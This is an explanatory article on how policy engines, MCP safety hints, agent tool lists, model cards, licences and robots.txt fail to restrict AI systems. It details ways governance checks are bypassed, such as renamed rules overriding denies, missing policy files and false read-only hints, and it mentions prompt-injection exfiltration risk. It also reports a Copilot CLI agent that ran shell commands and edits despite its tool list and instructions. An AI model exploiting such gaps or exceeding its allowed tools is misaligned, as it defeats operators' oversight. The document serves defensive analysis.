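Agent OS stops at the first rule that matches, so a rule that reads the label has no effect if another rule matches first. Microsoft tries to prevent this when a company sets rules for all its teams. In one example from the specification, a policy in the company's root folder has a `no-delete` rule with priority 200 that denies the `delete_resource` tool. A rule with the same name in a team's folder has priority 300 and allows the tool. When the engine merges the policies, it drops the team's rule because a lower folder may not override a deny.

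This protection depends on the two rules having the same name. If the team calls its rule `dev-cleanup`, the merge procedure keeps both rules and sorts them by priority. The team's rule comes first, matches, and allows the deletion. The team could also write `inherit: false` in its policy file, which excludes all policies from the folders above. According to another part of the specification, a deny from any source blocks the action, but the prescribed evaluation order does not ensure this.

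Adding more policy engines can also leave a label unread. In the "Defense in Depth" example in Microsoft's backend tutorial, Agent OS checks its own YAML rules, then OPA, then Cedar. The Cedar policy forbids writing to a resource classified as "restricted". The OPA policy allows anything an admin does and otherwise defaults to false, so OPA always returns a decision. Under the specification, the first backend to answer without an error decides the request. If an admin's agent tries to write to a restricted resource and no YAML rule applies, OPA allows the write and Cedar never receives the request.

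If OPA were down, Agent OS would consult Cedar, but the classification would still make no difference. The only permit policy in that Cedar file is for reading, so Cedar would refuse every write. The label therefore fails the substitution test whether OPA is up or down, even though it appears in a correctly written rule.

A policy can also contain a rule whose result the host never requests. One of the tutorial's Rego policies has a `deny` rule for non-admin requests of more than 8,192 tokens, the units in which language models process text. By default, the toolkit queries OPA only for the value of `allow`. Suppose an analyst's agent requests a web search with 10,000 tokens. The policy allows all web searches, so `allow` is true and the search goes ahead, even though `deny` would also be true. The author could fix this by adding the limit to the `allow` rules or by changing the query.

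### Engines with no rules loaded

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a developer who adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard shows the status "governed", although the engine has no rules and allows every action. Microsoft credits Periculo with identifying the risk in a red-team analysis, in which specialists look for weaknesses as an attacker would.

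Microsoft recommends using strict mode in production, so that every permitted action needs an explicit allow rule. The toolkit's `agt audit` command checks which policies are loaded and looks for permissive defaults. Microsoft is also working on a startup warning and on dashboard indicators that show whether rules are in force, rather than whether a program has imported the toolkit. These are good remedies, but until the indicators exist, the status "governed" is poor evidence that the engine would stop anything.

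Dhanave's project shows how a missing policy file can go unnoticed. The agent uses tools named `governed_calculator` and `governed_web_search`. If the policy file is missing, the program writes a line to its log and assigns the ordinary, unrestricted tools to those names. Dhanave chose this fallback so that the agent would keep working. The agent's list of tools includes the word "governed" whether or not the file is present. CapFence instead blocks actions when the policy file is missing, so a misplaced file stops the agent's work.

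A request can also determine which policies Agent OS loads. When a company keeps policies in separate folders, the engine uses the request's `path` field to find the ones that apply. If the request has no `path`, the engine skips this search and uses only the policies it has already loaded. A strict policy in a team's folder might therefore never apply because the host leaves out the path.

When a path falls outside the permitted root folder, the specification requires the engine to return an empty set of policies, so that an attacker can't direct it to a file of their choice. In this mode the default action comes from the most specific policy in the set, so the specification provides no default when the set is empty. For an engine with no policies loaded, the specified default is to allow. A developer who reused that default here would let through requests that the path check had identified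 as suspicious.

### Labels on retrieved text

Microsoft also acknowledges on its limitations page that the toolkit does not enforce data classification labels on the text an agent retrieves. In its example, an agent retrieves a confidential personnel document with a search tool and then summarises it in a Slack message. The policy permits both tools, so the engine allows both calls.

The engine checks the Slack message but has no record of where its contents came from. The "confidential" label is attached to the document, while the request to Slack contains text the model wrote. A stricter rule about `classification` would not help, because the request has no such field and a deny rule does not fire on a missing field. Denying by default would stop the message, but also every harmless message that lacked the label.

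Microsoft suggests limiting where agents can send data and blocking text that matches certain patterns, such as those for personal information. Pattern matching can catch an identity number, but it could miss a summary that reveals an employee is about to be dismissed if the summary contains no suspicious words. Microsoft also suggests adding software that labels the text before it reaches the agent. The host would then have to track those labels as the agent works.

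The host can include the labels of the data an agent has used in ACS's input, and a policy can compare them with the clearance of the tool the agent is trying to call. ACS keeps no record between calls, so it can't detect that the host has omitted a label from an earlier step. Tether, by contrast, tracks a file's sensitivity through the operating system and applies it to copies. With ACS, each company has to build or install the tracking itself, and a `clearance` field in the configuration file doesn't show that it has done so.

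### Audit-only modes

An author can make a single rule audit-only with the "audit" action in Agent OS or the "warn" verdict in ACS. Someone who reads such a rule can see that it does not block anything.

The choice not to enforce a policy is less visible when it is a setting in the engine. *Graduated Enforcement Modes* (2026), a design record for an extension to the PostgreSQL database, defines three modes for policies on AI agents. When an action violates a deny policy, `log_only` records the violation, `guide` turns the denial into advice, and only `enforce` blocks the action. New installations start in `log_only`, and the record recommends `enforce` for production after a trial period.

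If nobody changes the mode after the trial, the policy file still contains the word "deny" while every violation goes through. The log is then useful only if someone reads it. To know whether a policy blocks anything, an auditor has to check the mode as well as the policy.

An operator can require each governed tool in OpenClaw to declare its risk, sensitivity and owner, and OpenClaw's policy checker will report any tool that leaves one out. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, the checker "does not enforce tool calls at runtime", so changing a tool's declared risk from "low" to "high" does not make the checker block a call. Other OpenClaw settings may still restrict the tool.

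The checker is still useful for finding incomplete records and settings that have changed since a review. It also handles missing evidence better than many of the systems above. If a policy requires a particular container setting and the sandbox software can't show whether that setting is on, the checker reports it as unobservable instead of treating the requirement as met.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

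Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. Companies can mark emails as confidential and set data-loss-prevention policies that keep Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, Copilot nevertheless summarised confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft attributed this fault, which could look like another case of an unread label, to a code error and began releasing a fix in February.

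In this case, Microsoft had built a component to read the labels and keep the emails out of Copilot's answers, but the error let through emails in those two folders. Microsoft could restore the restriction by correcting its code, without asking companies to relabel their emails or rewrite their policies. An operator whose host never sends `risk_class` to the policy engine has more work to do, starting with adding the label to the request.

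A customer would have had trouble seeing the difference. Changing a draft's label, as in the substitution test, would have had no effect, just as if no component had ever read the label. A customer who tested only emails in the inbox could have concluded that the restriction worked everywhere.

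## Permission fields and safety hints in AI agents

A company that runs a policy engine can usually correct its own labels, but AI agents also rely on labels from outside developers, such as a note that a tool only reads data. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application find and call functions in other programs. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server, and the application that uses them is called a client.

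When a client asks for a list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language. Since March 2025 the standard has also let servers attach four true-or-false hints to each tool:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | true |
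| `idempotentHint` | The client can safely repeat a call with the same inputs | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems, such as websites | true |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints might delete data, that it deals with outside systems, and that repeating a call might do harm.

### What an untrusted hint is worth

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not check whether hints are true. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. In March 2026, the MCP project published a review of the hints that recounts an argument over this problem when they were first proposed. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how they could use it when they couldn't. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all tool annotations from untrusted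 servers, even the display title. Under the compromise adopted in the standard, clients should treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

A client that applies the defaults can ignore untrusted hints without becoming less safe, though it will be less convenient to use. Every default is already the most cautious value, so a hint can only match the default or signal that less caution is needed. A warning such as `destructiveHint: true` is still useful to a client that doesn't apply the defaults strictly, and the project acknowledges that clients vary in this.

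The label `readOnlyHint: true` is a claim about the server's code, and a client can't make it true by reading it. The client can enforce its own rule about when to ask the user. Suppose a server offers a tool called `tidy_folder`, and the client asks for confirmation before running any tool that isn't marked read-only. If the hint is set to `false`, the call waits for the user's answer. If it is set to `true`, the call runs immediately. But if `tidy_folder` deletes files, an incorrect `true` hint skips the confirmation that would have protected the user. To enforce the read-only claim, the operator would have to run the server somewhere it can't write, such as a sandbox with read-only access to the files.

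### How clients use hints

Confirmation prompts are the most common use of hints. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent chooses a tool marked destructive, the client can list the files and wait for the user's answer before running the tool. This works well when the server's hints are accurate, and there is good reason to trust the hints from many servers. For example, a company that runs its own MCP servers behind a sign-in system can rely on their hints far more than on those from a server that an employee found online.

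A policy engine can also use hints as part of its input. It might refuse to run destructive tools without approval, or block open-world tools once the agent has read private data. The second rule addresses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content may be able to trick the agent into sending the data out. The label on an email search tool can't reveal this danger, because it depends on the other tools in the session.

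The four hints supply only part of the information such a rule needs. An engine can use `openWorldHint` to identify tools that reach outside systems, but no hint identifies tools that read private data. At the time of the March 2026 review, contributors had five open proposals for new labels or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one together, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while using MCP in their own products. A working group was considering labels on individual results as well as on tools. Labels on results could help when documents lose their "confidential" label as an agent retrieves their text, as in the example from Microsoft's toolkit.

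Clients made little use of the hints. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, most clients treated installing a server as the sign of trust and made no further distinctions. No client let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in approval prompts. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. Some developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes instead, while large companies want more labels than MCP has.

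A client can also make a hint irrelevant by being stricter than the standard. According to GitHub's reference, Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, requires explicit permission for every MCP tool call, including read-only operations on external services. A server can't avoid the prompt by setting `readOnlyHint` to true. An inaccurate hint therefore can't do any damage there, but users have to approve harmless calls or permit them in advance.

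### Asking what a new label would change

Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft of one of the proposals that it wasn't clear "how a client would behave differently" if it received the new labels. The project has since made this the first question for anyone proposing a label. If no concrete action by the client depends on the label, it probably doesn't belong in the protocol. Each existing hint meets this standard in principle. A client can skip a confirmation because of `readOnlyHint`, show a warning because of `destructiveHint`, retry a failed call because of `idempotentHint`, and examine a result more carefully because of `openWorldHint`.

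Hefner's question is a good filter because people can ask it before the label exists, when it is still easy to leave out. But it is easier to satisfy than the substitution test, because a proposal passes if some client could act on the label, even if no client that people use ever does.

Companies can put their own labels in `_meta`, a part of the tool definition that accepts custom fields such as `com.example/risk-class`. The project recommends this for organisations that run both the server and the client, and for testing an idea before proposing it for the standard. An off-the-shelf client won't read a field it doesn't recognise, so if a company sets `com.example/risk-class: high` and connects the server to a commercial coding assistant, the label will reach the assistant but have no effect.

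The project's last question about a proposed label is whether it is a hint or a contract. A hint should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. A label that is worthless unless it is true needs to be a contract, and the project wants contracts enforced in the authorisation system, the network connection or the environment where the tool runs. For instance, an operator who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox. The maintainers chose names that end in "Hint" and state that the hints "aren't enforcement", so a manager who treats `readOnlyHint: true` as a restriction is relying on a guarantee that MCP doesn't provide.

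### How accurate and complete tool labels are

Some evidence on whether servers describe their tools correctly comes from a June 2026 study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. The researchers compared the description of each tool with its code. A language model sees only the description when it chooses a tool, so it has no way to notice a discrepancy. They defined a mismatch as follows, where F stands for a tool's functions and E for its effects on its surroundings:

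```
mismatch = (F_claimed ≠ F_actual) or (E_actual ⊈ E_disclosed)
```

A tool fails the first part if it does more or less than its description states, or something different. It fails the second part if it has any effect the description leaves out, such as changing a file's permissions during a search. A tool does not fail the second part just because its description lists an effect that never happens.

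The team built a program called DCIChecker to apply this definition to Python servers from several MCP marketplaces. For each tool, the program collects the main function, the helper functions it calls up to three levels deep, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then gives the description and the code to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, and asks in one prompt whether they are consistent and in another whether they are inconsistent, because the wording of the question affects the answer. If the two answers differ, the program uses a third prompt to decide between them.

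On 400 real tools that the researchers also checked by hand, the prompt about consistency found only 47% of the mismatches. The prompt about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure found 97% of the mismatches, and 4% of its alarms were false.

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. Of the tools, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 usable pairs of description and code. DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 of those pairs (11.2%), across 775 servers (35% of all servers). Sixty percent of the mismatches came from 183 servers.

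The true number may be somewhat higher. DCIChecker flagged only about one in nine tools overall, but half of the 400 tools checked by hand were flagged ones. The researchers found five mismatches among the 200 it had passed as consistent. If the error rates for flagged and passed tools in the sample each hold for the full set, about 2,200 of the 17,030 tools, or 13%, had a mismatch. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but missed mismatches probably outnumber false alarms.

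These figures measure the accuracy of tool descriptions, which is separate from the accuracy of safety hints. Shi and colleagues define a tool's description as its name, input format and text. The most common mismatch, at 35% of cases, was a description that listed functions the code lacked. If a tool is described as searching both cloud and local files but searches only local ones, its description is inaccurate, yet its read-only hint could be correct. Undisclosed effects are closer to what a false hint would hide. They made up a quarter of the cases, or roughly 470 tools, just under 3% of those examined. Even that group includes tools whose only fault was heavy use of computing resources. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 35% figure as the share of servers with false safety hints.

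The study still gives a reason to doubt hints from well-meaning developers. Descriptions can become wrong by accident, for example when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the text. A read-only hint could become outdated in the same way if a developer adds a feature that saves each user's search history.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 locally run servers published through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software, and tried to start each one once. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no hints. Developers seem to make this choice for a whole server at a time. Of the 194 servers with any tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had none. In a hand-picked set that included the official example servers, 41.5% of tools had no hints.

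Servers of the type that Afsar sampled make up about 31% of the registry, so the rate among remotely hosted servers could be different. The count also doesn't measure whether the hints were true. A client might not want to apply the cautious defaults because it would then have to treat all 1,626 unlabelled tools as potentially destructive, including any that only look up the time.

### Tool lists in agent files

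Users write permission labels too. In Copilot CLI, they can define a custom agent in a text file that starts with a few settings, followed by instructions for the model. A shortened example looks like this:

```
name: orchestrator
tools: [view, grep, glob, task]
```

The first three tools let the agent read and search files, and `task` lets it hand work to other agents. GitHub's configuration reference for custom agents describes the list as a filter on the agent's available tools. Leaving out `tools` makes every tool available, while an empty list disables them all. GitHub's software ignores names it doesn't recognise, so that one file can work in several products. Ignoring unrecognised names is safer in a list of permitted tools than in a list of safeguards, because an author who misspells `edit` should get an agent that can't edit.

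In April 2026 a user of version 1.0.19 reported that the tool list did not restrict the agent at all. The user wanted an orchestrator that would read code and delegate every change. The list left out the tools for editing files and running shell commands, and the instructions below it also prohibited them. The user tried five increasingly strict configurations, but the agent still ran three to nine shell commands and made two to five edits. Stronger wording in the instructions raised the delegation rate from zero to only about 5%.

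The user concluded that Copilot CLI did nothing with the list except pass it to the model as an instruction in the prompt. That explanation came from Copilot CLI's own reply when the user asked, and a language model can be wrong about the software around it. The evidence for the failure itself is stronger, because the recorded tool calls show that tools missing from the list still worked.

The user had started the agent with an option that approves all tool requests in advance, but that option should cover only the tools available to the model. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* describes tool availability and permission to use tools as separate controls.

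A user of version 1.0.53 later reported the opposite fault. When one agent called another from a plugin, the second agent received a fixed, restricted set of tools regardless of its own list, so agents meant to write reports couldn't save them. This fault is less dangerous, but the author's list still didn't determine what the agent could do.

It is unclear whether GitHub has fixed the April problem. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes GitHub's notes, lists two relevant changes dated 25 November 2026. One lets custom agents opt in to tools. The other makes subagents (agents called by another agent) respect the list in their file "even when the file has no prompt". Neither entry mentions the April report. The user in that report started the agent directly, with a file that contained a prompt, so the subagent fix appears to address a different situation.

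Dev Leader's *GitHub Copilot CLI Custom Agents and Skills* (2026), a developer's guide published a week before those notes, advised readers not to treat a `tools` list alone as a guarantee that an agent is read-only. It compared GitHub's documentation with the built-in help of version 1.0.114. It found that GitHub's pages differ on whether an agent with a list also keeps the usual default tools, and that a separate setting, `strict-tools-list`, removes those defaults. A reader who sees only `view` and `grep` in a file may therefore have to check for that setting too to know which tools the agent has. The guide recommends trying a task that the configuration should refuse, although its author had not run the examples.

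GitHub documents the equivalent command-line options as binding. With `--available-tools`, the model can't use any tool outside the list. With `--deny-tool`, Copilot CLI refuses the named tools even if the user has approved everything else. To prevent edits during a session, a user would have to deny shell commands as well as file writing, because a shell command can do anything the user's account can. These options apply to the whole session, so they may also stop the helpers that an orchestrator needs to make the changes. The April user wanted to limit only one agent, which the list in the agent file appeared to do.

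Even the binding options need testing. Until a November 2026 release, an empty value for GitHub's `--available-tools` option gave the model every tool, as if the user had left the option out, according to Releasebot. Under the option's help text, an empty value should have given the model no tools. GitHub treated this as a fault and corrected it. An empty `allowed_tools` list in Microsoft's Agent OS also permits everything, but that is the specified behaviour.

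### Fields that grant permission

A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as reviewing an article. In Copilot CLI, a skill can include a field called `allowed-tools`, which lets the agent use the listed tools without asking, although the name is easy to read as a limit. GitHub defines the field as a list of tools that are "automatically allowed when the skill is active".

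Suppose a team writes a skill for checking documentation and adds `allowed-tools: view, grep`. The agent can now read and search files without asking the user. If it tries to edit a file, the field doesn't stop it. Copilot CLI applies its ordinary permission rules, which normally means asking the user, but the edit goes ahead if the user has already approved all tools. Removing `grep` from the list would remove the skill's advance approval, but the agent would still have the tool.

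Mistaking the field for a restriction is more serious when it lists a powerful tool. An author who writes `allowed-tools: bash` to mean "this skill may run shell commands and do nothing else" leaves every other tool available and lets the skill run shell commands without the usual approval. A reviewer who makes the same mistake could approve the file because of the line that most needs scrutiny. Dev Leader warns against approving the shell broadly just to avoid prompts, and advises users to review a skill and its scripts before trusting it.

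GitHub's documentation gives these similar settings different effects:

| Setting | Tools on the list | Tools not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| `tools` in an agent file | available | unavailable |
| `allowed-tools` in a skill | run without asking | ordinary permission rules |
| `--available-tools` | available, but may need approval | unavailable |
| `--allow-tool` | run without asking | ordinary permission rules |
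| `--deny-tool` | refused | ordinary permission rules |

The table records the intended behaviour, which the April report contradicts for the first row.

Skills also have a field called `disable-model-invocation`. When it is true, the agent should not start the skill on its own. An author can test this by giving the agent a task that fits the skill's description and checking whether the skill loads. The field covers only the skill itself. If a company sets it on a skill for deploying software, the agent may still have other tools that can deploy software. A company that wants a person to approve every deployment therefore needs a control on the deployment itself.

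### Advisory and enforced boundaries

The April user's written prohibitions had almost no effect, but advisory labels can sometimes improve an agent's work considerably. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a format it calls a boundary contract. The contract lists, for each programming task, which files the agent may edit, which it should only inspect, which the task requires and which it must leave alone. A separate program prepares the contract from general knowledge about the project, without access to the correct answer.

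The researchers, who work at KPMG Korea, took 40 maintenance tasks from a company's software project with more than 2,900 Java and XML files. The same coding agent attempted each task twice, once with only the request and once with the contract as well. Both times it could search the whole project. The agent received the contract mainly as part of its task text, so the contract was a prompt-level instruction in a machine-readable format.

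| Result over 40 tasks | Request only | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Expected edits that the agent missed | 62 | 34 |
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| Serious defects | 52 | 26 |
| Tasks with the required tests | 11 | 26 |
| Fully acceptable results | 9 | 18 |

The contract may have improved results partly by helping the agent find the right files, which has little to do with permission. Eun and colleagues therefore looked at the 21 tasks in which both attempts changed at least one file in common. Unnecessary edits still fell from 29 to 9, and fully acceptable results rose from 7 to 11. This suggests that the contract also affected how widely the agent edited once it reached the right area, though the agent may still have used the contract to find the other files it needed.

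The pilot was small, with one project, one agent and a single run per condition. Reviewers judged the results from the code without running the project's full set of tests. A language model drafted the assessment, and a person corrected it. The pilot tested the contract only as a whole, so the results do not show whether marking files as protected had any effect, and listing the required files may have mattered more.

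The results also don't show how often the agent disobeyed. The researchers counted unnecessary edits against a separate record of the expected changes, and a contract could wrongly permit an edit missing from that record, so the 22 remaining edits are not necessarily violations. The pilot does show that a label can be useful even though nothing enforces it, since halving the number of serious defects is a large gain for a company that wants better code.

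A company that must prevent changes to a payment system needs a way to enforce that restriction. The researchers suggest that the agent's tools could let it read a protected file but reject any attempt to edit it. The same contract could then serve both as advice to the model and as input to the tools that enforce it.

Mistakes in the contract would do more harm if it were enforced. Some attempts in the pilot failed because the contract was too narrow. An agent with an advisory contract can still edit a file that the contract wrongly left out, whereas an enforced contract would block the correct repair. One remedy is to let the agent ask a person or another agent to extend the boundary. The researchers also consider letting the agent itself revise the contract and record its reasons. That would avoid delays, but the boundary would be advisory again because the agent could change its own limits.

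## Model cards, licences and requests to other organisations

An operator can put a check between an agent and its tools because the agent's requests pass through software the operator controls. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download has no such software, and neither does a website that sends its pages to any program that requests them. Both can attach labels about how the model or pages should be used, but the recipients decide whether to follow them.

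### What model cards are for

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each trained model come with a model card, a structured summary of its intended use, test conditions, performance and limitations (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *MetaGAI*, 2026). A hospital engineer might learn from a card that developers had tested an image classifier only on adults, and choose a different one for children.

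Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, stores each card as a text file with a block of metadata at the top. The card for an imaginary model might include these lines:

```
license: apache-2.0
Intended use: summarising medical articles
Out-of-scope use: diagnosing patients
```

The last line could be read as a ban on diagnosis, or the developers may only mean that they never tested the model on patients, which is useful to know but doesn't forbid anything. Even a ban would have no effect when the model runs. A downloaded model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produced, and the program that runs the model combines those numbers with the user's input without using the card. A clinic's software would get the same answer from the model if the card listed diagnosis as an intended use, so the line fails the substitution test.

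Developers can train a model to refuse medical questions, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a "safety card" that would make this plain. One of the boxes developers can tick states that no technical mechanism exists to enforce limits on use.

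### Counting safety terms in model cards

Early evidence suggested that many model cards were poor even as sources of information. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them in 2024 and, according to Zhang and colleagues, found that quality varied widely and that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Developers of open-weight models release the weights for anyone to run. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card and 425 had an explicit licence. Only 106 had an acceptable-use policy, which lists things the developer doesn't want people to do with the model.

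To measure how much the cards covered safety, the researchers searched them for keywords in twelve categories based on a risk framework from NIST. The most common category was information security, with at least one keyword in 288 cards. Next came chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, with 256. The researchers then tested whether a model's downloads predicted the number of keywords in its card, using the standard measure R-squared:

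```
R² = 1 − Σ(actual count − predicted count)² / Σ(actual count − mean count)²
```

An R-squared of 1 would mean that downloads predicted keyword counts exactly, and 0 that they did no better than the average. It was below 0.01 for every type of curve the researchers tried. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. Chae and colleagues conclude that developers' own habits determine what goes into a card, with little pressure from demand.

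This is good evidence that, within the top 500, a model's popularity is only weakly related to how many of these words its card contains. It is much weaker evidence about safety information, because some of the keywords are very broad. The CBRN list includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the information security list includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card with the sentence "The model's capabilities include translation" would count in both categories, which may help explain why those two ranked highest. Likewise, instructions for setting up a Python environment would count as a mention of environmental impact.

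Keyword counts also can't distinguish a test result from a vague warning. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections give only general disclaimers and don't describe the tests performed or the failures observed. A long card of disclaimers could score higher than a short one with a careful evaluation. A count also can't show whether a statement is true, or whether anyone who downloaded the model changed their plans because of it.

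### Licences that restrict use

Unlike a model card, a licence has legal force, because it sets the conditions on which the owner lets others use the model. Some developers include their prohibited uses in the licence. Meta, for instance, can terminate a company's permission to use Llama 4 if the company breaks the rules in its licence.

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are a family of licences that restrict how a model may be used. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) found them on 24% of the 174,163 Hugging Face model repositories that had a licence in January 2024. Almost all the use-restricting licences it examined had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

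Ordinary open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 have no such clauses. They give everyone broad permission to use, change and redistribute the work, which can conflict with a separate policy. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a usage policy on its website. Chae and colleagues found no reference to that policy in the models' cards or licences, so someone who downloads a Qwen model may never learn that it exists. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that people had no real notice of.

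Even a well-drafted restriction is hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues point out that these licences rely largely on copyright, which may not cover model weights, and that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect misuse.

The hosting platform can sometimes act on a licence instead. In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence in their published conclusions, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). But removing a model from a website does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

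### How licence terms get lost

Use restrictions often reach users only if several parties pass them on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a model, or a modified version of it, to include a copy of the agreement. A developer who leaves the agreement out breaks the licence, but the model still works, and the next user may not know that the restrictions exist.

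In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues measured how often licence terms disappear when developers build a model into an application. They searched GitHub, where developers publish code, for Python files containing the names of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models. They then analysed the code to confirm that each program called the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. Finally, they used a scanning tool to find the licences in each project and compared them with the model's licence.

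The researchers judged that 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application, or 35.5%, violated the model's licence. In 109,214 of those cases, the model had a machine-learning licence (the category that includes RAILs and the Llama licences) and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to an application that also had one.

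The 35.5% figure depends heavily on one legal rule. Machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if its own code has a different licence, and Jewitt and colleagues' compatibility table reflects this. Without the 109,214 cases counted under that rule, the violation rate would be about 5%. When the researchers applied two older compatibility tables, designed for ordinary software, they got rates of 3.2% and 1.1%. They argue that those tables miss the special terms of AI licences, and they are probably right. But many of the applications may contain only the model's name and fetch the weights from Hugging Face when they run. A court might not regard that as passing on the model, so the study is better evidence that the labels disappear than that a third of these links are unlawful.

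*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, found a similar pattern in 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In chains where every link had a known licence, machine-learning licences carried over in 55.8% of steps from dataset to model, but only 4.2% of steps from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence with use restrictions, and 314 of the 321 applications that use it and have a known licence had dropped that kind of licence. The sample covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, which may be why licences carried over more often than in the earlier study. The study also tracked only licence labels, so an application's documentation could still mention the terms.

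A model can also have a licence when some of its training data has none. Of the chains that began with a dataset with no declared licence, 88.8% led to a model that had one. The text-matching model `all-MiniLM-L6-v2`, which 1,656 applications in the study use, is labelled Apache-2.0, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence. The label doesn't establish that the model is free to use, though a developer who sees it will probably assume so. That assumption may be correct, since one US court has held that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use.

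Better labelling would help developers who want to follow the rules. The 2025 study's prototype tool could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the violations between models and applications. A developer who saw the right label would at least learn that a model's licence bans surveillance, although the application could still carry out surveillance. Jewitt and colleagues tell rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advise them to add contracts or gated access, where people need approval before downloading. Gated access controls who receives the weights, but not what those people do afterwards.

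### Robots.txt

Websites have made requests of this kind since 1994, when the robots.txt standard appeared. A site's owner puts a text file at a fixed address, with instructions for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. The following two lines ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to stay away from the whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A crawler that follows the standard downloads this file first and doesn't request the pages the file disallows. The crawler's own software reliably enforces the rule. But if a crawler skips the file and requests a disallowed page, the web server still sends it. The owner could enforce the rule by configuring the server to refuse requests from GPTBot, although a crawler might get past this by disguising its identity.

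Voluntary compliance has worked well in some areas. Marro, Chan and colleagues observe in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) that major search engines have consistently followed robots.txt, while programs built to gather as much data as possible often ignore it. They attribute the difference to incentives. A search engine benefits from good relations with the sites it lists, but a data collector may lose valuable text by obeying.

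### The ruling in Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

In December 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York considered whether robots.txt counts as an access control. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, CNET and other sites, had sued OpenAI for copying its articles. According to the court's *Opinion and Order* (2025), the company alleged that GPTBot had scraped its sites despite robots.txt files that disallowed it. One of its claims relied on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

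Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a person normally has to apply some information, process or treatment, such as a password, to get in. A crawler can reach a page without applying anything, by ignoring robots.txt. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn, and added that ignoring such an instruction isn't circumvention either.

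Ziff Davis then tried to strengthen its complaint by alleging that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey robots.txt automatically, that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use the file against GPTBot, and that OpenAI later reconfigured the crawler to bypass it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, refused to allow the amendment. Even if all of this were true, the file would impede a crawler only if the crawler's maker had chosen to make it obey. The allegations also show a practical weakness of such labels. A company can stop obeying a site's robots.txt at any time without any visible change to the file.

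Goldman points out in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the ruling interprets only the wording of section 1201. It doesn't decide whether ignoring robots.txt could count as trespass or break computer-access laws, although a company accused of scraping would probably cite it in such a case. The ruling also left other parts of Ziff Davis's lawsuit in place, as the headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) indicates. The court took the allegations as true for the purposes of the decision, so it didn't have to determine what GPTBot actually did.

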